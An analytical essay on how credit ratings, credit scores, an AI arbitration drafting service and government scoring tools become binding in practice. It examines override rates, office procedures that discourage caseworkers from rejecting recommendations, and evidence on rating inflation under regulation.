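On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG $85 billion. Government help eventually reached $182.3 billion, and all of AIG's creditors received what they were owed. The swaps that had caused little trouble were one reason for the rescue. On 14 September, an official at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had warned colleagues that if AIG collapsed, European banks would lose the protection the swaps provided and need more capital, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *September 2008*.

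Contracts and regulations could also amplify each other's effects. A separate staff report from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes how downgrades set off collateral calls at bond insurers. The bonds they had insured then lost their high ratings. As a result, some firms that held the bonds faced higher capital requirements, and money market funds, which could no longer hold them, sold into a falling market.

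### Ratings in the instructions to fund managers

In *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets* (2023), Baghai, Becker and Pitschner checked whether investors wrote fewer ratings into their contracts after the crisis. They collected 19,304 yearly summaries that 2,642 US bond funds filed with the SEC between 2010 and 2020. A program found the passage on each fund's investment strategy and searched it for agency names, letter grades and phrases such as "investment grade" and "high yield" (another name for speculative grade). The researchers did the same with 12,382 documents from 2,189 European funds based in Luxembourg. They left out American money market funds because regulation had shaped what those funds could buy.

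| Share of funds whose mandate refers to ratings | Earliest year | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| US, any reference | 90% (2010) | 94% |
| US, direct reference | 57% (2010) | 62% |
| Europe, any reference | 47% (2012) | 65% |
| Europe, direct reference | 23% (2012) | 30% |

A direct reference names an agency or a grade, or mentions rating agencies in general. The larger figures also count mandates that only say "investment grade" or "high yield". Including these seems fair, since both terms usually get their meaning from the agencies' scales, but it means the 94% is not the share of funds that name a particular agency or grade. Only about a third of US funds named S&P in 2020.

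The mandates vary in strictness. Some require a fund to invest "primarily" in investment-grade bonds, and others let it keep, say, 10% of its money outside the permitted range. Funds still stay close to their mandates. Those with investment-grade mandates held 96% of their corporate bonds in investment grade, compared with 7% for high-yield funds and 60% for funds that did not mention ratings. Departing from a mandate can be expensive. Schwab paid $119 million to settle a case in which investors alleged that one of its bond funds had deviated from its stated policies.

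A close match between mandates and holdings could simply mean that cautious managers write cautious mandates. Rating changes provide better evidence that the ratings are binding in practice. When an agency downgraded a bond to high yield, investment-grade funds became more likely to sell it and high-yield funds less likely. Managers of both kinds of fund saw the same news about the borrower, so their mandates probably explain much of the difference, although the managers may also have different preferences.

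The use of ratings grew even after the agencies had done so badly, perhaps because investors still thought well of the ratings they were using. The worst failures were in complex mortgage securities, while most of these funds bought corporate, municipal and government bonds. In a longer series starting in 1999, references to S&P and Moody's dipped slightly after 2009 while references to Fitch kept rising. This suggests slight damage to the two largest agencies' reputations.

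Competition between managers may also have played a part. Managers can sell a fund more easily if they promise to stay within investment grade than if they ask clients to trust their judgment, so their rivals have to make similar promises. More than 90% of new US funds referred to ratings from the start, which fits this explanation.

Another possibility is that the industry keeps using ratings out of habit. Fewer than 0.5% of US funds that referred to ratings dropped the reference in the following year. Using the same terms as everyone else is also convenient, because clients can compare funds and lawyers can copy wording that has worked before. The whole market might therefore keep a poor measure of risk even if a better one existed. But habit alone doesn't explain the growth in references, since about half of the US increase came from existing funds that added them.

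The researchers lean towards a lack of practical alternatives as the explanation. In a ProMarket summary of an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that financial contracts without ratings "may be infeasible". The evidence is consistent with that but can't establish it, because it would look much the same if investors used ratings out of habit. About a third of the European funds also managed without mentioning ratings in 2020, though the three US mandates the researchers reproduce that don't mention ratings were shorter and vaguer than the others. Index funds made up 35% of the American funds that never mentioned ratings. Some of these index funds may still depend on ratings, since many bond indexes select bonds by rating.

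The SEC removed ratings from the rules for money market funds, which the researchers had set aside. The share of these funds that mentioned recognised rating agencies by their formal name fell from 18% in 2015 to 1% in 2018, so their references seem to have followed the regulation. Other bond funds had mostly adopted such references by choice, and federal efforts to take ratings out of regulation did not affect those references.

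### Credit scores in mortgage contracts

Lenders write the output of a statistical model into contracts in much the same way. A FICO score, from the US company Fair Isaac, is a number between 300 and 850 that a model calculates from a person's borrowing record. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many American mortgages from lenders, began asking for FICO scores in the 1990s. Their guides, which form part of their contracts with lenders, later required the scores. For years the usual minimum was 620. A lender could still give a mortgage to someone with a score of 619, but would generally have to keep the loan or find another buyer for it. Above the minimum, the fees on a loan vary by score band, so a few points can change what the borrower pays.

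No law requires lenders to sell to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, but the two companies buy so many loans that their guides reach almost as far as a regulation. The guides gave FICO a position much like that of a recognised rating agency, and lenders who preferred another score still had to buy FICO's. In July 2025 the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees both companies, announced that lenders would be able to use a rival score, VantageScore 4.0, from a company that the three national credit bureaus own. If lenders can choose a score for each loan, they will have a reason to pick the one that puts the borrower in the better band, just as issuers can pick the agency that gives them the better rating.

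In November 2025 Fannie Mae also dropped the minimum credit score of 620 for loans that its own underwriting software assesses. That software still produces its recommendation by formula, so the change removed a cut-off on the credit-scoring model's output and increased reliance on the underwriting model's.

### Arbitration with an AI draft

Some parties can now agree to have an AI system draft the decision in their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) launched an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes. Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, describes it as the first time a major arbitration body has let parties choose such a system. The AI arbitrator has its own rules. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, its training drew on the reasoning in more than 1,500 of the association's construction cases.

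Both parties have to opt in, or the case follows the ordinary procedure. They submit their claims and evidence, and the AI system summarises them for the parties to check. It then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award (AAA-ICDR, 2025). A human arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and issues the final award. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke calls this a "supervised workflow" and stresses that the human remains responsible for the decision.

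Formally, the parties have agreed to be bound by the arbitrator's award, and the AI draft is only advice to the arbitrator. A rating trigger, by contrast, gives the other party a right to collateral as soon as the agency acts, without anyone reviewing whether the downgrade was justified. The arbitrator's review is important because courts don't normally rehear an arbitration on its merits. A losing party can ask a court to set the award aside only on narrow grounds, such as a seriously unfair procedure. It might argue that the arbitrator merely signed the system's draft and so never really decided the case, as the parties had agreed. The association could check for this by giving arbitrators closed cases with the drafts' conclusions reversed and seeing whether their awards changed too.

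For now, the service covers only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without live witnesses. Mayer Brown (2025) writes that it is not yet clear whether parties will trust the system enough to use it for other kinds of dispute.

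## How office procedures make a recommendation hard to refuse

Most people whose cases pass through a scoring tool in a government office never agreed to its use, unlike parties to a construction dispute who let software draft their award. Often no statute or contract attaches consequences to the score. The official who decides is free to reject the recommendation, but whether officials do so depends partly on how much trouble doing so would cause them.

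Office procedures can make a recommendation harder to refuse in four ways, even for an official who thinks the tool is poor. The recommendation may already be on the form, so it takes effect unless someone changes it. Refusing may take work that agreeing doesn't, such as writing down a reason. Managers may judge staff by how closely they follow the tool. An official who departs from the recommendation may get the blame if the case goes badly, while one who followed it can point to the software.

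Research on deference has mostly looked at the official's mind. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one has the information to see that it is wrong. *How Context Matters*, a study of oversight in Polish job centres, argues that the setting also matters, and groups its influence under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Training on the weaknesses of algorithms may help an official who trusts the software too much, but it won't help one who already distrusts it and has four minutes for each case.

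### A reason for refusing and none for agreeing

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to find people against whom it might take enforcement action. The tool uses fixed rules, without machine learning, to search the ministry's records and recommend a next step, such as preparing someone's removal from the country. Much of what outsiders know about IPIC comes from redacted training manuals that campaigners obtained through freedom of information requests. Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint by a London campaign group to the data protection regulator, describes the manuals in detail.

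A caseworker who opens a recommendation to remove someone sees tabs about the person's documents, family, vulnerability and any barriers to removal. The caseworker can accept the recommendation without giving a reason, but to reject it they must pick a reason from a list, which includes "reason not listed", and they may add an explanation. They then have 5 days to reverse an acceptance or 20 days to reverse a rejection.

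The list by itself is a small obstacle to refusing, since choosing a reason takes seconds. According to the manuals, the reasons help the ministry find faults in the rules and the data. But caseworkers who accept a bad recommendation leave no explanation to study, so the faults that staff miss stay in the rules. The two deadlines are harder to interpret. Privacy International sees them as a nudge towards agreement, because a refusal can be reconsidered for four times as long as an acceptance, but the ministry may simply want accepted cases to move on.

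In a dispute over how much of this material it had to publish, the Home Office said it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and has no targets for acceptances or rejections, according to the *Decision notice* (2024) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It added that clicking "accept" does not itself start anything, because staff still have to enter the action in the main casework system. The manuals also tell staff who reject a recommendation to update other systems, so that the tool doesn't propose the same step again. Both choices therefore require data entry, which narrows the gap in effort, but staff who reject a recommendation must also give a reason.

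The ministry's own evaluation of the pilot is the best evidence that the design has an effect, but it is weak evidence. It noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous way of working, but Privacy International, which quotes the phrase, gives no figure. The increase could have come from better recommendations or from refusing them becoming a nuisance. The evaluation also found that staff chose "not listed" disproportionately often, and it recommended changing the list. The list may have omitted the real reasons, or staff may have clicked whatever got them to the next case. Either way, the ministry was learning less from refusals than it had intended.

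The Home Office also maintains that IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should work on next. Privacy International replies that a recommendation for a particular enforcement step leads to that step, so there is little difference between sorting cases and deciding them. Even an order of work is hard to refuse, because a caseworker can reject the case on the screen but not the decision to leave another case off it. The person left off the list usually benefits in immigration enforcement, but in an office that hands out help, the same design could leave someone waiting although no member of staff had turned them down.

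### A form without the third option

From November 2022 the Home Office used a related tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, to review people on immigration bail who had to wear GPS ankle tags. Every three months an official had to consider whether tracking was still appropriate. The official entered facts about the person, and the tool calculated a "harm score", which set a minimum time on the ankle tag. The tool then recommended either keeping the tag or moving the person to a handheld tracker, which requires a fingerprint several times a day. It also filled in parts of the review form.

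The training materials told staff to consider whether the tracking was proportionate, and the official could in principle have stopped it. But the tool never recommended stopping, and Privacy International found that the tool's forms had no standard text for doing so. The standard text they did have stated that the tool had already taken proportionality into account. An official who wanted to end the tracking would presumably have had to write their own decision and contradict a sentence the software had put in the file under their name.

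The Home Office carried out 1,768 of these reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023, when it says it used the tool in every case. It ended tracking in 0.9% of them, or about 16. Privacy International takes this as evidence that the human review was defective. The figure is some evidence of that, but it needs to be compared with reviews done without the tool, because an office that favoured tracking would rarely have ended it whatever the form looked like. Officials also seem to have considered ending tracking mainly when a tagged person or their lawyer objected in writing, and the quarterly figures would not include those reviews.

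The Home Office may hold the figures for such a comparison. It says that it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because it lacked evidence that the tool made the work more efficient, and that officials now do the reviews by hand. If officials have ended tracking more often since then under the same policy, the form would be a likely cause of the difference. The date of the change is uncertain, though, because a May 2024 letter from the ministry about one tagged person still referred to an automated recommendation.

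The harm score was binding in a way that the form was not. According to Privacy International, officials had no authority to shorten the minimum period, even if they thought the score exaggerated the danger. For that part of the decision, the score was a rule, more like a Basel risk weight than advice. Officials could change the other output on the same case, though doing so was inconvenient.

### Six changes in a thousand

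Poland has a recorded override rate, and interviews help to explain it. Between 2014 and 2019 its job centres had to place every unemployed person in one of three "profiles", which determined what help the person could apply for. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how software assigned the profiles by adding up points for the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from registration data such as age and education, and a counsellor filled in the other sixteen during an interview. An answer could add as many as 8 points, and a higher total meant the tool rated the person as less employable.

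A total above 22 put someone in the second profile, which offered the widest range of help. A total above 59 put them in the third profile, which held about a third of the unemployed. People in the third profile lost access to nearly all training and subsidised work, though they kept free health insurance without having to look for a job. A single point could make that difference. The software gave every woman one point for her sex, so a man with 59 points stayed in the second profile, while a woman with otherwise identical answers had 60 and fell into the third.

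Counsellors could change the result, but they had to type a justification, and a green warning on the screen reminded them that the system registers all such changes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that counsellors altered only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had altered at least one. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people in 2014, so this rate comes to between one and two changes per caseload.

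In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less, which left about 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. If a justification took four minutes to write, it used up the time for another interview. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute the low rate partly to this extra work and partly to counsellors knowing that the ministry could check every change.

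Counsellors may also have agreed with most of the profiles. But in an official evaluation, 44% of job-centre staff called the tool useless for their everyday work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Staff can find a tool useless without thinking its results wrong, and the evaluation appeared several years after the count of changes. Even so, trust alone is unlikely to explain why counsellors left 99.4% of profiles unchanged.

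The override rate also misses a second way of disagreeing, which was to choose the answers. The unemployed person spoke freely and could not see the list of permitted replies, so the counsellor had to decide which one came closest. These are some of the options for two of the questions, with their points:

| Answer the counsellor could select | Points |
|---|---|
| Registered mainly to get a pre-retirement benefit | 8 |
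| Registered mainly to get health insurance | 4 |
| Registered mainly to get unemployment benefit | 2 |
| Registered mainly to get job offers or training | 0 |
| Has no chance alone, and the agency should find the work | 7 |
| Has a chance, but needs the agency's support | 0 |

Someone who said "I'll need your help to find anything" might fit either of the last two rows. If their other answers came to 55 points, the counsellor's choice of row either kept them in the second profile with 55 or moved them to the third with 62. The counsellor didn't have to justify either choice, and neither set off a warning.

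In interviews, counsellors described doing this kind of thing. The question about obstacles to finding work had 22 possible answers, none of them homelessness, so one counsellor selected "too much competition" for clients whose main problem was having no address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile, whatever the automatic score. GISWatch adds that staff sometimes adjusted the profile to suit the unemployed person's wishes.

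Brayne and Christin saw something similar in an American police department and a criminal court, in a study that Lee and colleagues summarise. Staff resisted algorithmic tools, and where the tools took hold, discretion tended to move to less visible parts of the work. In Poland, this less visible discretion left unemployed people worse off than open overrides would have. The ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire so that people could not tailor their answers to get a better profile. Unemployed people could not see what the counsellor had ticked and had no right to appeal against the result.

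If someone had secretly reversed the profiles calculated in Poland after the interviews, counsellors would probably have let most of the reversed profiles stand. By that test, the profile was binding in practice. But the test misses any influence the counsellor had already had on the score. With credit ratings, a fund manager who disagrees with S&P has no say in the facts its committee considers, but the borrower does, and also pays the agency. Pressure on the inputs to a rating therefore comes from the party being assessed, whereas in Poland it could come from the official who was supposed to check the result.

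Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind the profiles in 2018, and the government stopped using them the following year. The national audit office had also found that excluding people in the third profile from most programmes was discriminatory.

### Targets and blame

Home Office managers can run reports on everything their staff did in IPIC over the past week, month or six months. If the ministry is right that it sets no targets for agreement with the tool, these reports help manage the workload. Poland tied money to performance, but not to agreement with its tool. Job centres with better results received extra funds, which they could pay out as bonuses, and staff responded by giving programme places to the people who looked most likely to succeed. This gave counsellors a reason to keep a promising client out of the third profile, whatever the client's score.

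A limit on how often reviewers may reject a tool's advice penalises correct refusals as much as mistaken ones. Suppose a tool gives bad advice in 8 of every 100 cases, and an employer tells its reviewers to reject the advice in no more than 3. A reviewer who spots all 8 errors has to let 5 stand. The employer's statistics would then show 97% agreement with the tool, although its advice is right in 92% of cases. Reviewers also have to save their refusals for the worst cases, without knowing whether a worse one will arrive next week.

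A bond fund's allowance for holdings outside investment grade is a similar limit, because the manager can act on a disagreement with the rating agencies only until the allowance runs out. But the fund publishes its limit, so investors can decide whether to accept it. A target for staff is internal, and the people whose cases it affects may never hear of it.

Superiors may also check one kind of decision more strictly than another. Privacy International draws this conclusion from the tagging tool's training materials. If an official kept someone on an ankle tag, the quality check led to a report with feedback. If the official moved the person to the handheld tracker, the check could send the case back for correction. The tool sometimes recommended the handheld tracker itself, so the stricter check did not penalize departures from its recommendations as such. But an official who wanted to avoid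 returned work had a reason to question lenient recommendations and accept strict ones.

The risk of blame can also discourage people from departing from a recommendation. In Poland, a counsellor who changed a client's profile had to give written reasons in a record that the ministry could inspect. If the client then did badly, an inspector could find fault with those reasons. In the other 99.4% of cases, the profile stood as the software's result and nobody asked the counsellor for reasons. Kentucky's judges face a similar risk when they depart from the recommended default, as did the retirement-plan managers in *Glennie* if they bought from an insurer rated below investment grade.

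Fear of blame does not always lead officials to follow a recommendation. Lee and colleagues also describe a study by Stevenson and Doleac of Virginia's introduction of risk scores for sentencing people convicted of felonies. Higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient with young defendants who had high scores, and they used the scores less over time.

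Youth is probably a special case. Many people accept it as a reason for mercy, so a judge who cites it has a defence that doesn't depend on the score. A counsellor with a hunch about one client has much less to write under "justification". If this is right, a requirement to give reasons deters refusals based on something particular to the case more than refusals based on a ground the office already recognises. Yet a person who knows the case is supposed to notice such particulars.

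### Which errors people catch

A human reviewer is most useful when the tool is wrong. Sele and Chugunova found that people monitoring a tool were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate. Lee and colleagues, who report this finding, connect it with oversight that has become mechanical.

Reviewers may also miss large errors because they have no estimate of their own to compare with the tool's. A case that misleads the model, because it is unusual or the records are poor, may also be unclear to the reviewer, who then has only the model's number to go on. In an office with this pattern, an override rate of 5% would be less reassuring than it looks, because staff would be correcting cases in which little was wrong.

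Child-welfare hotline workers did better. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that they were less likely to follow the tool when the score on their screen was an incorrect estimate of the risk to the child, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval, a heavier requirement than choosing a reason from IPIC's list.

Both findings make sense if extra work deters staff from acting on weak doubts more than on strong ones. A worker who vaguely feels that the score is too low may not go looking for a supervisor, but one who has just heard something alarming that the score clearly does not reflect probably will. Polish counsellors, at 15 seconds a question, may seldom have formed strong doubts. If so, requiring a signature or a written reason to override the score does limited damage where staff know their cases well, and much more where they have no time to get to know them.

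Refusals can make decisions fairer as well as more accurate, but they don't always. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners used an algorithm to help decide which reports about families to take further. Cheng and colleagues found that the screeners' own judgment narrowed the gap between Black and white children from 20%, under the algorithm alone, to 9%. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges overrode the default in favour of harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. A high override rate is therefore not, by itself, better evidence of good decisions than a low one.

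A score can also influence officials who don't follow it. In laboratory experiments, Green and Chen found that risk assessments could change how people weighed risk against other considerations. Someone deciding on bail might reject a recommendation to detain, yet still think more about the risk of a new crime, and less about the defendant's job and family, than they would have without a score. An override rate would not reveal this effect, and neither would reversing the recommendation, because both versions draw attention to risk. A trial that withholds the score from some decision-makers is better suited to detecting it.

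### College advisers and admissions officers

Georgia State University took part in a randomised trial of intensive advising for students who entered in 2016. It assigned 520 students to a small team of specially trained advisers, who used software that predicted which students were at risk of failing, and 517 to ordinary advisers. After four years the first group's grade average was 0.16 points higher, and after six years its graduation rate was 7% higher. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) examined how much of the advisers' work depended on information the software could not have had.

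The researchers studied advisers' records of 5,269 meetings. After each meeting, the adviser recorded what they had done from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling. The researchers then compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm. If, among such students, those sent to career counselling later got different grades from the rest, then either the advisers had chosen them because of something missing from the data, or the counselling had affected their grades, or both.

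Five kinds of intervention showed such a link at the usual 5% significance level. If the researchers tested all 20 kinds, chance alone might have produced one or two of these links. They estimated that advisers plausibly used context the algorithm lacked to help target about two in three interventions. The advisers' written comments fit this estimate, since they mention things like money troubles, career plans and problems at home.

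That estimate is only plausible. Schechtman and colleagues show that expert choices should produce such a link, but that the link does not prove expertise, because an intervention that helped every student equally would produce it too, even if advisers had assigned it by lottery. The risk predictions from those years were also unavailable, so the study could not measure how often advisers went against them. Of the eleven institutions in the trial, only Georgia State had clear gains, which could reflect its advisers or many other local differences.

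The advisers' task also differed from the Polish counsellors'. Each warning identified a student who might fail, and the adviser could choose from 20 possible responses, so there was hardly a recommendation to refuse. This may be better than asking somebody to confirm or reject a single answer, though the trial did not compare the two designs.

The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues is stronger evidence that experts can resist a score. A more favourable score made no meaningful difference on average, even where the two models disagreed substantially about an applicant. The experiment took place in the 2021–22 admissions cycle, when fewer applicants were submitting test results, applications had risen and officers were short of time, so time pressure alone does not produce deference.

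The office also seems to have put little pressure on officers to follow the score in other ways. There was no cut-off to apply, so officers had to reach a decision whether or not they looked at the score, and they had a full file to base it on. Since colleges admit students for several competing reasons, nobody could easily prove later that an officer had been wrong to ignore a low score. A few officers might still have followed the score while others reacted against it, and the average would not show this.

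### Why a correct refusal often goes unrewarded

In these cases, people refused advice when they had relevant knowledge that the tool lacked, enough time to apply it and a practical way to record a different answer. The hotline workers had enough of all three to get a supervisor's approval. The officials who reviewed ankle tags had no standard text for ending the tracking, even if they read the whole file. Polish counsellors had a box for their objections, but so little time to fill it in that they often expressed their knowledge through the questionnaire instead.

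People also refuse more often after they have seen a tool make mistakes, although not always wisely. In experiments on algorithm aversion, people who had watched an algorithm err gave its forecasts less weight, even when it still did better than the human alternative. Other experiments have found that lay people give more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. The Virginia judges who gradually stopped using risk scores may have learned where the scores went wrong, or may have overreacted to a few memorable failures. Officials who never hear how their cases turned out can't learn from a tool's mistakes or overreact to them.

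Experience of a rating's failures matters less to someone who has to follow it anyway, such as a fund manager whose mandate requires investment-grade bonds. An official with an advisory tool usually has more freedom, but less to gain from disagreeing than an investor who is free to act. An investor who thinks a downgrade is mistaken can buy the bond cheaply and make money if they are right. A caseworker who rightly rejects a recommendation has spent extra time on the file and put their name to the decision, and may never find out that they were right.

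## What happens to a judgment once others are bound by it

Once a high rating brings a legal or contractual benefit, a rating agency's income depends less on sound analysis and more on giving companies the ratings they want. In a 1995 speech that Soroushian quotes, Thomas McGuire, an executive vice president of Moody's, said that once governments use ratings in regulation, issuers pay for "not credibility with the investor community, but a license from a government".

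Calomiris's *The Debasement of Ratings* uses "inflation" only for deliberate over-rating and treats ratings based on flawed measures of risk as a separate problem. Researchers can't distinguish the two from default records alone, because highly rated bonds default too often in both cases. To identify inflation, they have to show that ratings vary with the benefits attached to them.

### When an agency gains by not checking

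In *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*, Opp, Opp and Harris model an agency whose ratings both inform investors and determine how regulators treat them. The agency has to spend money to find out which borrowers are sound. Investors are fully rational and know how the agency behaves, so it can't fool them.

Suppose, for example, that a hundred borrowers each want to sell a bond for $100. Half the bonds are good and worth $102 to an investor, and half are bad and worth $96. Checking a borrower costs the rating agency $0.50. Only borrowers with a high rating pay a fee, and the agency can charge them everything investors will pay above $100. Investors also get a regulatory benefit, such as a lower capital requirement, from each highly rated bond they hold.

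| Regulatory benefit per bond | Agency's profit if it checks and rates only the good bonds highly | Agency's profit if it rates all 100 highly without checking |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | $0 |
| $2 | $150 | $100 |
| $3 | $200 | $200 |
| $4 | $250 | $300 |

With no regulatory benefit, the agency has to check the bonds to earn anything. If it rated them all highly, investors would value each at the average of $99, and no borrower could raise $100. With a benefit of $2, investors would pay $101 for an unchecked bond, so the agency could earn $1 on each of 100 bonds, or $100 in total. It would still earn more by checking, because it would make $4 on each of the 50 good bonds, or $150 after $50 in checking costs. If the benefit rises above $3, the extra fees from bad borrowers exceed what the agency gains by sorting them, and it stops checking.

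Investors then knowingly pay $103 for a bond worth $99 on average, because holding it saves them $4 elsewhere. The people the capital requirement was supposed to protect, such as a bank's depositors, lose out because the rule now treats good and bad bonds alike.

The threshold is lower for bonds that are harder to assess. If checking cost $0.80 per borrower, the agency would stop checking once the benefit reached $2.40. This fits the model's prediction that rating inflation is more likely in complex securities.

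Opp and colleagues also find that a rule favouring high ratings can make ratings more informative. Suppose checking costs $1.20. Without a rule, the agency would lose money by checking, so it would rate nobody. If the rule adds a benefit between $0.40 and $1.60, checking becomes worthwhile, so the rule in effect pays for the research. The model predicts trouble when the benefit is large compared with what the agency can earn by telling good borrowers from bad.

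### A cheaper rule for commercial mortgage bonds

A January 2002 change in American bank rules on commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS) let researchers test this. CMBS are bonds backed by pools of loans on offices, shops, hotels and other buildings. The junior bonds take the first losses and so protect the senior ones. If a deal contains $1 billion of loans and $850 million of its bonds are rated AAA, the AAA bonds have a cushion of 15%. A rating agency that accepts a smaller cushion for the same loans gives a more generous rating.

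Before 2002, a bank needed 8 cents of capital for each dollar of investment-grade CMBS. The new rule cut this to 1.6 cents for bonds rated AAA or AA and to 4 cents for those rated A, but left BBB bonds at 8 cents. If capital costs a bank an extra 5 cents per dollar each year, as in the earlier Basel example, the change saved it 32 cents a year on a $100 AAA bond, or $3.20 over ten years before discounting.

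Stanton and Wallace (2012), in *CMBS Subordination, Ratings Inflation, and Regulatory-Capital Arbitrage*, found that yields on AAA and AA commercial mortgage bonds then fell relative to yields on corporate bonds with the same rating. Yields on BBB commercial mortgage bonds did not, which suggests that investors were paying for the capital relief.

They also looked at bonds that had started below AA, comparing commercial bonds with residential mortgage bonds because capital requirements for the residential ones had not changed. Between 1998 and 2010, 20.9% of rating changes on the commercial bonds were upgrades to AA or better, against 11.9% on the residential ones. The commercial bonds were less likely than the residential ones to get such upgrades in 1998–2000 and much more likely in 2001 and 2002, but the difference had largely disappeared by 2004.

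Meanwhile the cushions shrank, although the loans had not become noticeably safer. The average loan stayed between 65% and 70% of the property's value. Stanton and Wallace calculate that if the 2005 deals had kept the cushions of 2000, the senior bonds in most of them would have lost nothing.

The evidence on prices is stronger than the evidence on cushions. Cushions had been shrinking since 1997, and agencies could say that they had been too cautious with a new kind of bond and had relaxed as they saw how few loans defaulted. The price comparison is also limited, because it begins in 2002 and can't show whether yields were already converging before then.

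Bond ownership is a further difficulty. By Stanton and Wallace's own figures, commercial banks held only 8.5% of CMBS in 2007 and insurers held 50.1%, yet the insurers' capital charge on highly rated bonds was the same before and after the change. Banks may still have set prices if they were the most eager buyers. Insurers had long had a reason to prefer the bonds, because they needed several times as much capital to hold the underlying loans. This could help explain why the cushions began to shrink so early. An's *What is subordination about* found only a weak relation between cushions and credit risk, and considers the bargaining power of issuers, agencies and investors as another explanation.

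### Falling standards without a new rule

Standards for residential mortgage bonds also fell, without a similar change in the capital rules. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) covers 3,144 subprime and "Alt-A" deals from 2001 to 2007, backed by about 12 million loans. Alt-A borrowers had better credit records than subprime borrowers but often gave little proof of income.

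To judge whether a cushion was adequate by a risk estimate the agencies could have made at the time, the researchers built a simple model of mortgage defaults and re-estimated it for each half-year's deals, using only earlier data. Between early 2005 and mid-2007, the predicted default rate rose sharply but the cushions stayed about the same. After adjustment for risk, the cushion below AAA fell by 13 percentage points in subprime deals and by 3 points in Alt-A deals.

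Slowing house prices account for about half of this fall. The agencies may have chosen to look past short-term price movements, as they do when rating companies, but that would not explain the other half. They may also have reacted late, because loans from 2003 to 2005 had few early defaults, which could have made the next deals look safer than they were. Or they may have relaxed their standards because business was booming and each deal brought a fee. This last explanation fits the timing in 2005–07 but not in 2001–04, when the market was also growing and the cushions became thicker.

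Deals with many "low-doc" loans, for which borrowers offered little proof of income, defaulted more than their cushions implied, both in the earlier deals and in those from the peak. Such loans are harder to assess, so Opp and colleagues' model could explain some rating inflation even if the rule stayed the same. As the share of low-doc loans in subprime deals grew from 25% in 2001 to 46% in 2006, checking became more expensive and the threshold at which agencies would give up checking fell. But the same pattern would appear if issuers were choosing among agencies that disagreed more about loans that were hard to assess.

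The ratings still carried some information about risk. Deals with larger cushions against losses generally contained worse loans, so the agencies were distinguishing riskier deals from safer ones. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* (2018) describes later research in which AAA-rated subprime securities performed better than other segments of the market between 2007 and 2013.

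### Who pays, and who can go elsewhere

In *Ratings Reform* (2011), the Columbia law professor John Coffee puts the main blame on issuers both choosing and paying the agency, rather than on the regulatory licence. When agencies mostly rated companies, no client brought in more than 1% of their business. Mortgage deals came from a few investment banks, and by 2007 the six largest handled more than half of the market. Each could threaten to take a steady stream of deals elsewhere. A former Moody's managing director told a Senate committee that even a small loss of market share could get a manager fired.

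If Coffee is right, more competition would make ratings worse, because issuers could more easily pressure one agency by threatening to hire another. Partnoy's argument suggests competition would improve ratings, since he argues that agencies can be careless without losing business partly because the SEC protects them from competitors.

Issuers can raise their ratings by shopping around even if every agency is honest. Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a bond one notch too high, correctly, or one notch too low, independently of the others. A single agency's ratings are then right on average. But if an issuer gets ratings from two agencies and publishes only the higher one, the published rating is about 0.4 notches too high on average. If it publishes the highest of three, the average error rises to about 0.7 notches.

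Payment and regulation changed at different times in the 1970s, so their effects can be studied separately. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' grades for the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2011). S&P graded more strictly than Moody's until it began charging issuers. Its grades then rose by about a fifth of a rating category, matching Moody's. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade.

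The higher grades may still have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default relative to agencies paid by investors. The comparison by Jiang and colleagues can't settle whether the higher grades were more accurate, because a grade that matches Moody's isn't necessarily wrong.

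The SEC began recognising agencies in June 1975, almost a year after S&P's switch. *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?* (Behr, Kisgen and Taillard, 2014) used only Moody's ratings, to keep S&P's change in payment from affecting the results. It compared companies that already had a rating in May 1975 with companies that first got the same rating between July 1975 and the end of 1978, and followed both groups until 1987. The second group defaulted more often. The published version, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, adds that companies first rated Baa under the new rules were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade.

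The difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rules had changed in other years, so a gradual trend probably didn't cause it. But the older group had kept its grades through the recession of 1973–74, so it may have contained stronger companies than the newcomers.

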